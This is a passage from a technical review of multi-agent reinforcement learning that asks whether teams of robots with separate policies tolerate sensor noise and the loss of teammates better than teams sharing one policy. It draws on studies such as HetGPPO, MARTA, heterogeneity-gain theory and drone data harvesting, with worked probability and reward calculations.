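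MARTA, which Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, starts from the objection that constant attack makes a team overcautious. It adds two learning components to an ordinary training method. At each time step, the Switcher decides whether any agent should malfunction, and which one. The Adversary then controls that agent, either with random actions or with actions chosen to hurt the team. The Switcher learns to maximise

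−E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ + c · Iₜ) ]

where rₜ is the team's reward and Iₜ is 1 when the Switcher causes a fault and 0 otherwise. The Switcher thus gains whatever the team loses but pays c for every fault. If c is 0.5, a fault that costs the team 0.3 in future reward isn't worth causing, while one that costs 0.8 is. In a simulation of cars crossing a junction, the Switcher learned to strike mainly at the intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave.

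Mguni and colleagues tested teams of three to eight agents at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, one particular agent can malfunction. At the next, the program picks which agent can malfunction at each step. At the hardest, any agent can malfunction, and the pattern of faults differs from the one in training. At each step, a fault occurs with a fixed probability, between 0.1 and 0.6 in the main comparisons, and takes over the agent for that step. With four agents, a fault probability of 0.1 and a random choice of agent, each agent malfunctions on average once every forty steps. They mention stuck actuators as a motivation, but they tested random and worst-case actions, not permanently stuck agents.

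Mguni and colleagues presented MARTA at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It raised the average return under faults in every game they tested, for example from 0.65 to 0.94 in a foraging game. Like RADAR's tests, theirs score the team during the faults and so measure robustness. Neither paper compares diverse teams with teams of identical agents. RADAR's agents all have separate networks, and MARTA's gains are measured against other training methods.

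### Choosing a score

Suppose team A scores 1.00 under normal conditions and 0.70 under noise, while team B scores 0.80 and 0.64.

| | Normal | Under noise | Loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Team B | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% |

Team A scores higher under noise, and the robustness formula ranks it first, so it is the better choice for deployment at this noise level. Team B loses about half as much and keeps a larger share of its normal score. That gives some reason to think its behaviour is less sensitive to noise, but part of its smaller loss may reflect its lower normal score.

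The ranking may also change with the amount of noise. If both scores fall linearly as noise increases, the teams score the same at about 1.4 times this noise level, and B leads 0.48 to 0.40 at twice this level. Detecting such a crossing requires measuring performance at several noise levels rather than one.

Percentages also depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If a team that did nothing would score 0.60 in this task, only the points above 0.60 reflect what the agents achieve. Team A then keeps 0.10 of 0.40, or 25%, and team B keeps 0.04 of 0.20, or 20%, so the order reverses. MARTA's reported gains have the same problem. In the junction game its return rose from −54.2 to −48.2, which Mguni and colleagues report as an 11% gain. Adding 60 points to every score would leave the game unchanged but make the gain 103%.

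Scores also differ in how they combine several tests. Phan and colleagues report the worst result because good results on easy tests can hide a serious failure in an average. A team that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 after losing each of its three members in turn has a higher average (0.63) than a team that scores 0.6 every time, but its worst result is much lower. Adding tests can lower the worst result but never raise it, so teams must face the same tests for a fair comparison.

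Another option is to count disturbances. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy's breaking point as the number of disturbances needed to push its chance of success below a required level. A drone that flies close to some trees may reach its target in calm air but crash after one gust, while a longer route leaves room for error. In one example, an opponent who always interferes once and sometimes a second time breaks the strategy with 1.1 disturbances on average, but the worst-case count is 2 because a single disturbance is never enough. The method requires an explicit model of the environment, which experiments with neural-network policies usually lack.

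### A fair test of diverse and identical teams

To attribute a difference in robustness to diversity, an experimenter has to keep other differences between the teams small.

**Normal performance.** The two teams should score about the same without a disturbance, or the comparison runs into the problem of teams A and B. In the passage task, the shared policy never gets through the wall, so its response to noise would mean nothing. Tasks that both teams can solve are a better choice. The experimenter could also train the better team for less time, although *Empirical Study* found that robustness can keep changing after normal performance levels off. DiCo is cleaner where it applies, because it can hold teams with the same architecture at several levels of SND.

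When each agent has its own network, the agent's identity is built in, so a shared policy should receive an agent index. The experimenter should add noise only to sensor measurements, not to the index, because a robot doesn't need a sensor to get its own index. If the task depends on a physical property such as size, the shared policy should receive that too. Otherwise the comparison also reflects a difference in the information the agents have.

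**Network size.** Eight separate networks have eight times as many weights as one shared network of the same shape. With 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs, the totals are 45,072 and 5,634. A shared network needs about 200 units per layer to match the larger total, but each agent then runs a much larger network than its counterpart in the diverse team, so it makes sense to test the shared policy at both sizes. A larger shared network may still perform worse than separate networks, since enlarging the shared network failed to solve Christianos and colleagues' coloured-landmark task.

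**Number of training runs.** Results in reinforcement learning vary widely with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA with three seeds. In one StarCraft scenario with three units, it raised the average return from 2.57 to 5.57, with standard deviations across seeds of 3.14 and 1.74. The difference of 3.00 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. With 20 seeds and the same averages and spread, the difference would be 3.7 times its standard error, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

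**Team size.** In a team of two, losing one agent leaves no team, and a role has a spare only if both agents share it. With larger teams, the experimenter can vary the number of roles and the number of agents per role separately. The effect of losing an agent also depends on the task. Prorok and colleagues point out that some tasks gain roughly in proportion to the number of robots, as when each moves its own boxes in a warehouse. Others need a minimum number of robots, as when a chain of them relays messages to a base, or need one robot of each kind. Losing one robot out of ten might cut the warehouse's output by a tenth but break the relay completely.

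**Kinds of disturbance.** Resilience to one kind of disturbance is poor evidence of resilience to another. *Empirical Study* found that robustness to noisy actions did not carry over to noisy observations, and that robustness to disturbances affecting all agents did not carry over to those affecting only one. Prorok and colleagues cite an argument from control theory that reducing errors at some frequencies in a simple feedback system increases them at others, so a system tuned against one kind of disturbance becomes more fragile to another. A comparison of diverse teams with teams of identical agents should therefore test both sensor noise and the loss of agents, each at several levels. It should also give both teams the same training and state which of these disturbances that training included.

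## Fixed roles and noisy observations

Sensor noise is the disturbance under which researchers have compared diverse and identical teams most directly. The argument that diversity helps has four premises:

1. Many tasks need agents to do different things at the same moment.
2. Agents that share a policy respond alike to the same input, so the policy can give them different roles only if something in their inputs tells them apart.
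3. Noise can corrupt that information and put an agent in the wrong role.
4. An agent with its own policy has its role fixed in its weights, where noise can't change it.

If all four hold, a team with separate policies should cope with more noise than a team with a shared policy. Bettini and colleagues made this argument in 2023, in the paper that introduced their classification of robot teams, and the same group ran the main experiments on it.

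### How a shared policy tells agents apart

Bettini and colleagues call the process "behavioral typing" and divide it into two kinds. Explicit typing uses the agent index, which doesn't depend on any sensor. In inferred typing, or role inference, the policy infers each agent's role from ordinary observations. When two robots carry a package, for example, a shared policy can treat the one farther from the goal as the rear carrier.

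Role inference is easier when the robots differ physically, because the difference may show up in how they move. For example, a heavy robot accelerates more slowly than a light one under the same force. When the robots are identical, the policy has to infer roles only from where they are and what they are doing.

Bettini and colleagues compared shared and separate policies using two versions of one system. In both, each robot encodes its observation as a list of numbers, sends the list to its teammates, combines the messages it receives with its own data, and chooses an action. All robots use the same weights in GPPO, while each has its own in HetGPPO. Neither version has a memory, so each action depends only on the current readings.

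### A heavy robot and a light one

The simplest test has two robots of different mass on a straight line. Each measures its own position and velocity, sends both to the other, and chooses a force. The shared reward rises with the speed of the faster robot and falls with the energy the team uses. The best plan is for the light robot to go at full speed while the heavy one stays still.

HetGPPO learned this plan in its simplest form. The heavy robot's network outputs no movement and the light robot's network outputs a strong push, whatever the readings. GPPO also earned the maximum reward, although its two robots run the same network, so swapping their velocities swaps their forces. When both robots are at rest, they have the same input and push equally hard, which makes the light robot move faster. The policy then uses speed as a stand-in for mass, so the faster robot keeps pushing and the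 slower one stops.

Bettini and colleagues then added random errors of up to 0.3 in either direction to the trained robots' readings. HetGPPO's behaviour did not change. Under GPPO, the errors sometimes made the heavy robot appear to be the faster one, and the heavy robot moved.

This case shows the mechanism clearly, but it is weak evidence for the size of the benefit elsewhere. The best policy here does not use its sensors, so sensor noise cannot affect it, but most robots need their sensors for more than working out their role.

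### How often noise reverses the roles

Suppose the light robot is truly faster by D, and each of the two velocity readings has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −d and +d. The robots swap roles if the heavy robot's error exceeds the light robot's by more than D, because the readings then come out in the wrong order.

The difference between two such errors, x, follows a triangular distribution. Its density is (2d − |x|)/4d², which is highest at zero and reaches zero at ±2d. The part of the triangle beyond D is itself a triangle, with base 2d − D and height (2d − D)/4d². Its area is half the product of the two:

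P(swap) = (2d − D)² / 8d², for D < 2d

If D is 0.2 and d is 0.3, this is 0.4² / (8 × 0.09), or 22%. Only the ratio of D to d matters:

| True difference ÷ largest error (D/d) | Chance of a swap at each reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.67 | 22% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 3% |
| 2 or more | 0% |

The roles are therefore least reliable at the start, when both robots are nearly at rest and the choice between them is nearly random. An early mistake can also last. If the heavy robot pushes for long enough to become the faster one, the policy will then give it the light robot's role even with perfect readings, because the policy treats the faster robot as the light one.

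A policy without memory also makes the decision again at every step. With a 22% chance of a swap at each step and independent errors across steps, the chance of ten steps without a swap is only 8%.

The calculation assumes that both robots act on the same two readings, as they would if each measured its own speed and sent the result to the other. An error then swaps their roles but still leaves one robot in each role. If each robot measured both speeds itself, with separate errors, the two could disagree. At a 22% error rate, they would choose the same role 35% of the time, so either both or neither would push.

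### Giving way in a corridor

In the second test, two identical robots start at each end of a corridor wide enough for only one, and each has to reach a goal at the opposite end. Two recesses in the middle let one robot move aside while the other passes. Each robot observes its own position and velocity and communicates them to the other.

Both versions learned the task, but HetGPPO needed about 20 training iterations and GPPO about 300, averaged over ten runs. At 200 episodes per iteration, that is roughly 4,000 episodes versus 60,000. Parameter sharing usually speeds up learning, but here most of GPPO's training went into learning how to decide which agent gives way.

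Bettini and colleagues then tested the trained teams with noise they had not met in training. They added uniform noise to every observation at 50 levels from 0 to 2, ran each team 100 times per level, and scaled rewards so that the noise-free result was 1. In the heavy-and-light task, GPPO's reward fell quickly as noise increased. In the corridor, it failed almost as soon as any noise was added. HetGPPO tolerated more noise in both tasks, but in the corridor it completed only about 20% of runs at high noise levels. With separate weights, the robots could still decide who gives way despite the noise, but they had to steer through a narrow gap using inaccurate position readings.

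A single role swap does less harm here than in the heavy-and-light task, because either robot can give way equally well. The trouble comes from switching back and forth, which happened when Bettini and colleagues ran the same controllers on two RoboMaster S1s, small wheeled robots that can move in any direction. A 12-camera motion-capture system tracked their positions. Before the test, the researchers adjusted friction and maximum acceleration in the simulator until it matched the real robots.

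In simulation, both teams finished all ten runs within 15 seconds. On the real robots, HetGPPO did as well as in simulation, but GPPO finished only five of ten runs within the 60 seconds allowed. Because the layout is symmetric, GPPO could not tell the robots apart by position alone, so it relied on their velocities. Delays and estimation errors made it hard to tell whether a robot was moving towards the centre or away from it, so the robots repeatedly exchanged roles near the recesses and zigzagged instead of passing.

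This is the best evidence that the problem matters outside simulation, since nobody added noise and the shared policy had been flawless before the transfer. But the sample is small. If the two controllers had the same underlying success rate, a gap as large as ten against five would still arise about 3% of the time. The runs also reuse the same trained controllers, so they don't show how much the result would vary with newly trained ones.

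### A bar with an off-centre load

The third test needs both sensing and a division of roles. Two identical robots hold the ends of a bar and must carry it lengthwise through a single gap in a wall. A weight sits off-centre on the bar, so the same force moves the two ends differently. This difference appears in the robots' velocities. Without noise, GPPO learns to use it and solves the task just as well as HetGPPO.

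Bettini and colleagues first added noise during training. They trained five teams of each kind at each of seven noise levels and recorded the success rate after 1,000 iterations. At a noise level of 0.2, HetGPPO succeeded in more than 80% of episodes and GPPO in fewer than 40%.

The shared policy, GPPO, did much worse even though it had the chance to learn to allow for the noise. But part of the gap may reflect slower learning, since GPPO needed far more training in the corridor even without noise, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

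The follow-up in *System Neural Diversity* avoids this problem by adding noise only after training. Both kinds of team reached the maximum reward, but the SND of the separate policies was clearly above zero. The researchers then froze the policies, added uniform noise at ten levels up to 2, and ran 50 episodes per level. The team with separate policies kept more of its reward as noise increased. Because both teams started from the same reward, the result is the same whether one compares absolute scores or losses.

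The researchers checked whether the difference could be due to chance with Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two samples without assuming that they are equally spread out. The p-values were low at high noise levels, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. However, the test treats individual episodes as the sample, so it can show that the trained teams differ, but not that newly trained teams would differ in the same way. Evidence for that depends on the number of training runs, and there were only three of each kind.

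### Soccer players in an unfamiliar formation

Observations can also become misleading without noise if a clue that identified roles in training disappears. Bettini and colleagues tested this with simulated five-a-side soccer teams, each with a large, slow goalkeeper, medium-sized defenders, and small, fast attackers. During training, the players always started in the same formation, with one at the back, two in the middle and two in front. The players on one team shared a policy, and the other team had an SND target of 0.2.

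The researchers then started both teams in a line, with the players in random order. The diverse team's players kept their roles wherever they started. The other team's policy had inferred roles from starting positions, so now every player followed the same strategy whatever its body.

The demonstration is persuasive about the cause but weak as a measurement. Bettini and colleagues show example games and tables of behavioural distances, but no scores for the new formation. The tables add little for the team with the shared policy, since its distances are always zero. Starting position was also always a reliable clue to a player's role, so training gave the shared policy no incentive to learn a better one. Training it from random formations would have shown whether it could infer roles from the players' movement instead.

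### Would an index or a memory be enough?

The experiments so far show that role inference can be fragile, but they don't show that a team needs separate policies. There are other ways to make roles secure, most obviously by giving a shared policy each agent's index. In the heavy-and-light task, such a policy could learn that robot 1 stays still and robot 2 pushes. Noise in the velocity readings would then have no effect on the roles.

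Bettini and colleagues did not give the shared policy an agent index in any of their noise experiments. In *System Neural Diversity* they explain that both kinds of team received the same inputs. The comparison was still uneven, because separate networks have each agent's identity built in, whereas the shared policy had to infer it from noisy measurements.

Bettini and colleagues reject indexing for a different reason. They argue that a single network has difficulty learning several distinct behaviours. Their evidence comes from two tasks without noise, the rowing task and Pac-Men. In Pac-Men, four agents start at a crossroads, can see only their immediate surroundings, and earn a shared reward for eating food at the ends of four corridors of different lengths. Without an index, a shared policy sends all four agents the same way. Agents with an index could spread out, but over six training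 runs they learned more slowly and earned less than agents required to have a high SND.

The other support comes from Christianos and colleagues. In their coloured-landmark experiment, indexed policies got worse as the number of colours grew, but their full results are much more mixed. The table gives each method's highest average return. Higher is better, so the best scores on the landmark tasks are those closest to zero.

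| Task | Agents (types) | Separate networks | Shared, no index | Shared, with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 15 (3) | −190 | −612 | −221 |
| Landmarks | 30 (5) | −401 | −1,438 | −547 |
| Landmarks, different sensors for each type | 30 (5) | −398 | −1,423 | −948 |
| Warehouse | 8 (2) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.4 |
| Warehouse | 16 (2) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 |
| StarCraft battle | 10 (3) | 72 | 129 | 168 |

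Indexing was clearly worse than separate networks on the landmark tasks, where each agent receives frequent feedback and can easily learn its own destination. It was clearly better in the larger warehouses, where a robot earns a reward only when it delivers a shelf of its own colour. This rarely happens, and robots with separate networks learned almost nothing. With a shared network, the other robots also learn from one robot's success. The indexed results varied widely between training runs (21.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1), but the separate networks never came close.

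The StarCraft battle is the most relevant row because it is the only task where all agents receive one common reward. The indexed policy scored more than twice as high as separate networks, and even the shared policy without an index beat them. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units needed to act alike, for instance by firing at the same enemy, and that sharing a policy made it easier to learn from a team reward. The first premise fails here, at least in part, because the agents gain little from acting differently.

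These results do not show whether indexing helps under noise. An indexed policy might be harder to train in some tasks but steadier once trained. It might also be fragile, because during noise-free training both the index and the robots' speeds indicate which robot is which, and the reward favours neither. A network that learned to rely on speed would still confuse the roles when noise appeared. Training with some noise would favour the index, which stays reliable. Testing this would therefore require indexed policies trained both with and without noise.

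Another option is to give the policy each robot's physical traits, such as mass or size, as fixed numbers, since these don't change from moment to moment. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The whole team shares one set of trained parameters, but the robots can end up with different policies, so the method falls between a fully shared policy and separate ones. The corridor robots are physically identical, but a convention such as "the robot from the west gives way" would be enough if the policy's inputs include a fixed direction.

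Richer observations can also help a shared policy divide up the work, as Amir and colleagues found when agents could see farther. However, noise can affect those observations too.

Memory addresses the problem by making inference more reliable. GPPO chooses roles from a single set of readings, whereas a policy with memory could average several. In the example with D = 0.2 and d = 0.3, averaging ten readings of each speed would reduce the chance of a swap from 22% to about 0.5%, if the true difference stayed the same and the errors were independent. Memory would also let a robot keep its role, which would prevent the zigzagging in the corridor.

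Averaging observations doesn't remove a constant error, such as one from a badly calibrated speed sensor, and it takes time, which a robot may not have. Two robots in an exactly symmetric situation also need something to break the tie before either has a role to remember. Randomness in their actions or the noise itself can do this.

Comparing HetGPPO with a shared policy that has both an index and a memory would show how much of HetGPPO's advantage comes from its separate networks. Until someone runs this comparison, the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that agents with fixed identities cope better with noise than agents that must infer their roles from each new observation.

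### From two agents to larger teams

Bettini and colleagues ran all their noise experiments with two robots, in tasks that require the robots to act differently from each other. The problem could be worse or milder in a larger team.

A larger team could do worse because it has more roles to confuse. Suppose five robots take different roles according to their speed, neighbours in the ranking differ by D, and the largest error d equals D. Each of the four neighbouring pairs has a 12.5% chance of appearing in the wrong order, so the expected number of reversed pairs at each step is 0.5, compared with 0.125 in a team of two.

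The problem could be milder in larger teams, which often have several agents per role. Swapping two defenders changes nothing, and one confused agent out of ten may matter less than one out of two. The net effect of team size depends on the task and can't be determined from experiments with two robots.

Recent work on larger or more varied teams adds noise but doesn't compare how shared and separate policies handle it. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) studied HetNet, a system that gives each class of robot its own policy. Its noise test used three simulated agents on a small grid. Two could see and searched for a target. The third could capture it but had no sensors and depended entirely on 16-bit messages from the others.

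The noise affected these messages rather than the observations. At a fairly poor signal-to-noise ratio of 3.24 decibels, the formula Seraj and colleagues used implies that each bit has a 2% chance of flipping, so about 28% of messages contain at least one error. The team did only 4.57% worse than with perfect communication. Its performance dropped much more when the noise increased with the distance between agents, and under the strongest noise it took about 20 steps to finish, the same as a team that couldn't communicate.

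HetNet's agents have roles fixed by their class, and their performance fell only slightly at moderate noise, as the argument for separate policies would predict. But the team trained with the noise, so it could adapt. The researchers also compared HetNet only with itself, not with a shared policy under the same noise, and did only three training runs. The experiment also shows that agents with fixed roles still need accurate messages, since an agent that knows its job is to capture the target must still be told where the target is.

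*DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) comes closer to testing a shared policy in a larger team, with four simulated robots working on warehouse deliveries, search and rescue, or mapping. Alqithami trained one shared policy on robots with a full set of sensors, froze it, and deployed it on robots whose sensors differed. In the most severe condition, three of the four robots had only one type of sensor each, and the fourth had a badly degraded sensor.

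The frozen policy's reward, averaged over five runs, hardly changed between full sensors and the most severe condition. It went from 254.7 to 251.6 in the warehouse, from 16.0 to 16.1 in search and rescue, and from 4,770.5 to 4,784.0 in mapping. A shared policy can therefore keep its reward through serious sensor problems, at least in tasks that don't depend on distinct roles. The mapping task, for example, rewards robots for covering ground and spreading out.

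However, average reward may be too coarse a measure. DC-Ada adds a small adjustable filter to each robot's observations, so robots that share a policy can respond differently to the same raw reading. In the most severe mapping condition, the filters raised the share of episodes in which the team covered at least 75% of the map from 4.0% to 12.4%. Average coverage rose only from about 0.656 to 0.675, and average reward was slightly lower, at 4,721.8. The improvement in completion persisted when Alqithami added noise, missing readings and delays.

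The advantage did not extend to every task. In the warehouse, reward was about the same with the filters as with the plain shared policy (253.0 against 251.6), while rescaling each robot's readings to a standard range raised it to 268.9. In search and rescue, the filters lowered reward from 16.1 to 15.2 but raised the success rate from 12.5% to 14.7%. A designer with a shared policy can thus sometimes correct for poor sensors by adjusting its inputs, without training a separate network for each robot, but the best correction depends on the task.

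## Losing an agent: specialists, spares and generalists

A role fixed in an agent's weights survives sensor noise, but if the agent breaks down, the role goes unfilled unless a teammate can take it over. The harm from losing an agent therefore depends on how much the team gained from having different roles and on whether the survivors can change theirs. Amir and colleagues, who defined the heterogeneity gain, worked out for a broad class of team rewards when different roles help.

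### When different roles pay

In their model, each of N agents divides one unit of effort among M tasks. Effort is an abstract quantity, such as how close a robot is to a goal. The reward has two levels. An inner function, T, turns the efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer function, U, combines the scores:

R = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) )

If T is the maximum, a task needs only one committed agent, as when a team looks for a lost object. If T is the minimum, a task goes only as well as its least committed agent allows. At the outer level, a minimum means that the team must cover every task, and a maximum means that one well-done task is enough. The heterogeneity gain, ΔR, is the best reward when agents can divide their effort differently minus the best reward when they must all divide it in the same way, as identical agents do.

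The results depend on whether a function rewards concentrated or even effort. Suppose two agents split a total effort of 1 on a task as either (1, 0) or (½, ½). The first split majorizes the second, meaning it has the same total but is more unequal. A function is Schur-convex if a more unequal split never lowers its value, and Schur-concave if a more unequal split never raises it. The maximum is Schur-convex (1 for the first split, ½ for the second) and the minimum is Schur-concave (0 for the first, ½ for the second). The mean is both, because it depends only on the total.

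If T is strictly Schur-convex and U increases with every task score, then ΔR > 0, unless identical agents do best by putting all their effort into a single task. The proof starts from the best team of identical agents and concentrates its effort without changing the total on any task. For example, suppose three agents each give two thirds of their effort to task 1 and one third to task 2. Two of them can instead work full time on task 1, and the other on task 2. The tasks still receive total efforts of 2 and 1, but each total is divided less evenly among the agents, so both scores rise.

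If T is Schur-concave, ΔR = 0, because spreading each task's total effort evenly over all the agents never lowers a score and makes the agents identical.

The last main theorem applies when task scores are never negative, always add up to the same total, and are zero for a task that nobody works on. If the outer function U is strictly Schur-convex, ΔR is again zero, because the best plan is to put everything into one task, which identical agents can do as well as any others.

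If a task's score is the sum of some function g of each agent's effort, T is strictly Schur-convex whenever g is strictly convex. With g(r) = r², one full-time agent scores 1 and two half-time agents score ¼ + ¼ = ½, so concentrating the effort gives a higher score. With g(r) = √r, the full-time agent still scores 1 but the half-time pair scores 1.41, and the gain is zero.

The table shows ΔR when each level is a minimum, mean or maximum and there are at least as many agents as tasks. The first entry in each cell applies when agents can divide their effort freely, and the second when each agent must pick one task. ⌊N/M⌋ is N/M rounded down.

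| Outer function | T = min | T = mean | T = max |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = min | 0; 0 | 0; ⌊N/M⌋/N | (M − 1)/M; 1 |
| U = mean | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | (M − 1)/M; (M − 1)/M |
| U = max | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

Different roles help most when U is the minimum, so the team has to cover every task, and T is the maximum, so each task needs only one agent.

Amir and colleagues tested these predictions by training teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network, using nine runs for each reward. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the measured gains matched the table exactly when each agent had to pick one task, and were within about 0.06 of it when agents could divide their effort. The agents in this game observe nothing, so a shared network cannot give them different roles.

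The pattern also held in tasks with moving agents. When two agents had to reach two goals, the gain was clearly positive for two rewards: 0.21 with U = min and T = max, and 0.12 with U = mean and T = max. For the other rewards it was near zero or slightly negative, because separate networks took longer to learn to head for the same goal. In a game of tag with two chasers and two evaders, the gain was largest (3.47) when the team earned a reward only after catching both evaders.

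Amir and colleagues also developed Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), an algorithm that looks for the reward that most favours diverse teams. It trains a team with separate networks and a team with a shared one in the same simulated environment, and measures the difference in their returns. It then calculates how each reward parameter affects that difference and adjusts the parameters to increase it, which requires a differentiable simulator. In the two-goal task, HetGPS started with the mean at both levels and moved T towards the maximum and U towards the minimum, as the theory predicts. It reached the same result from the opposite starting arrangement.

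The gain also shrinks as agents observe more. In the two-goal task, a shared network at first sent both agents to the midpoint between the goals. Amir and colleagues then gave the agents a sensor for detecting each other and gradually increased its range from zero to 0.35. As the range grew, the agents learned to choose different goals and the gain fell towards zero.

### The cost of a loss

The effect of losing an agent is easy to work out for the reward that most favours specialists, although Amir and colleagues did not remove any agents. Each task is scored by the highest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the reward is the lowest of these scores.

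With two agents and two tasks, specialists put full effort into one task each and earn 1. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort equally, which earns ½. If one agent breaks down, a surviving specialist that cannot switch leaves the other task undone, and the reward falls to 0. A surviving agent that splits its effort equally still earns ½.

With four agents and two specialists per task, each task has a spare, so losing any one agent leaves the reward at 1. There are six ways to lose two agents. In two of them, both losses fall on the same task and the reward is 0. In the other four it stays at 1, so the average reward is 2/3.

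| Team | No loss | One loss | Two losses (average) | Three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Two identical agents | ½ | ½ | – | – |
| Four specialists, two per task | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Four identical agents | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Which team is better also depends on how likely a loss is. Suppose each agent fails independently with probability q before the work starts. Two specialists earn 1 only if both work, so they average (1 − q)². Two identical agents earn ½ if at least one works, so they average ½(1 − q²). The averages are equal at q = 1/3, and the specialists do better below that. With two specialists per task, the team averages (1 − q²)², while four identical agents average ½(1 − q⁴). These are equal at q ≈ 0.58. At q = 0.1, the four specialists average 0.98 and the four identical agents 0.50.

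In this example, diverse teams with spares do better on average than identical teams at any plausible failure rate. A designer who cares most about the worst outcome would still prefer identical agents, since they never earn less than ½ as long as one of them works. Another drawback of the spares is that two of the four specialists add nothing to the reward unless a teammate fails.

The trade-off disappears when only the total effort on each task matters. Two agents that each split their effort equally between two tasks then give each task a total of 1, as two specialists do. After one loss, the identical team earns ½ and the specialists earn 0. The strategy game Colonel Blotto, in which colonels distribute troops over battlefields, works this way if colonels on the same side can pool their troops, and Amir and colleagues show that its heterogeneity gain is zero. The gain measures the reward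 a designer gives up by choosing identical agents, so when it is zero, they tolerate a loss better without earning less as a full team.

All these figures rest on the assumption that specialists cannot switch goals. A surviving specialist that noticed the loss and split its effort would earn ½, the same as the identical agent. A team of such specialists would earn 1 while everyone worked and ½ after a loss, so it would never do worse than the identical pair. The objection to diverse teams therefore applies only to teams with rigid roles. With a shared policy and a sensor for teammates, two agents might choose different goals, and a lone agent might cover both as well as it can. However, the policy would need to have learned what to do alone, and the experiment with the wider sensor range did not test that.

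Bettini and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They compare over-specialised teams to over-specialised species, which can die out when conditions change unexpectedly, and suggest that SND could help designers balance specialisation against redundancy. In the four-agent example, the spares lower SND to two thirds of its value for two specialists and raise tolerance to loss. But SND would be a poor guide by itself, because the half-and-half team has an SND of zero and tolerates three losses, yet earns only half the reward.

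### Drones and swarms that lose members

The most direct recent test of agent loss uses a shared policy. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting*, trained simulated drones to collect readings from sensors on the ground. A sensor transmits its data once a drone comes within 20 metres. The team receives a reward for each sensor it collects and, at steps when it collects none, a penalty proportional to the share of sensors still uncollected. Each drone observes its own index, the 12 nearest uncollected sensors and up to seven of its nearest working teammates.

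Their method, F-MADDPG, builds on a common way of training teams, in which each agent acts on its own observations while a second network, used only during training, evaluates the actions of the whole team. When a drone fails, it disappears from its teammates' observations. F-MADDPG needs no substitute value for the missing drone's position, because its attention layers can take any number of inputs and a mask removes missing drones from the calculation.

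Lamenza and colleagues trained F-MADDPG on teams of one to eight drones. After every step, each working drone failed permanently with probability p, except that the simulator always kept one drone working. They trained one policy at each of three values of p and tested each policy at all three, with 2,000 missions per test:

| p in training | Success, p = 0 | Success, p = 0.0005 | Success, p = 0.002 | Mean time, p = 0 |
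|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% | 31.22 s |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% | 36.18 s |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% | 32.93 s |

Failures during the test made almost no difference. The policy trained without failures took 31.16 seconds on average at the highest failure rate, against 31.22 seconds with no failures. Training with failures did not consistently help.

These failure rates are low, however. At p = 0.002, a drone has about a 6% chance of failing within 30 steps. If a step lasts about a second, a team of five would lose a member in about a quarter of its missions.

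In a harsher comparison, Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy on teams of varying size and another only on teams of five, both without failures. They tested both policies with five drones at values of p from 0 to 1. At p = 1, four of the five drones disappear after the first step. As p increased, the success rate of the policy trained only on teams of five fell sharply, while the other policy's stayed high. The drones in each team shared one network, so sharing alone did not make a team tolerant to loss. Practice with smaller teams made the other policy tolerant, because losing a drone left the team in a situation it had already met in training.

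This practice helped drones working alone the most. Lamenza and colleagues drew team sizes with probability proportional to 1/N, so 37% of training missions had a single drone, compared with 12.5% if all eight sizes were equally likely. This raised the success rate of single drones by 9.7 percentage points and the average over all team sizes by 3 points.

Success is also a lenient measure, since the team only has to finish within 500 seconds. A single drone took 119 seconds on average and a team of eight took 25. However, two drones took longer than one (149 seconds), and five took longer than four (46 seconds against 38). Extra drones should not slow a team down, so the policy probably handled some team sizes badly. Lamenza and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, so it is hard to tell which differences would recur in a new training run.

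The task suits interchangeable agents, because any drone can collect from any sensor. The study also did not compare identical drones with drones that had separate policies, so it shows that identical agents can cope with losses, but not that they cope better than specialists.

Work on robot swarms has produced similar results. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes a test on open water in which eight robots that shared one evolved controller monitored an area for 15 minutes. The researchers took out four robots after five minutes and added two after ten. Coverage fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The swarm kept working, but the remaining robots did not make up for the missing ones. In *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), 100 simulated agents following the same rule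 arranged themselves in a square lattice. When the experimenters removed 30 of them at random, the rest still formed the lattice.

Other swarms have distinct roles but let robots exchange them. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), robots form a hierarchy under a "brain" robot. If the brain or any other robot at an inner level fails, another member automatically replaces it. Tests included a simulated swarm of 65 robots, each with a one-third or two-thirds chance of failing. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports a learned search-and-rescue policy in which, when some robots fail, the rest redistribute the jobs of searching, relaying messages and responding. Neither paper compares its swarm with one whose roles are fixed, but both support the point that a role is hard to replace only when it belongs to one particular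 robot.

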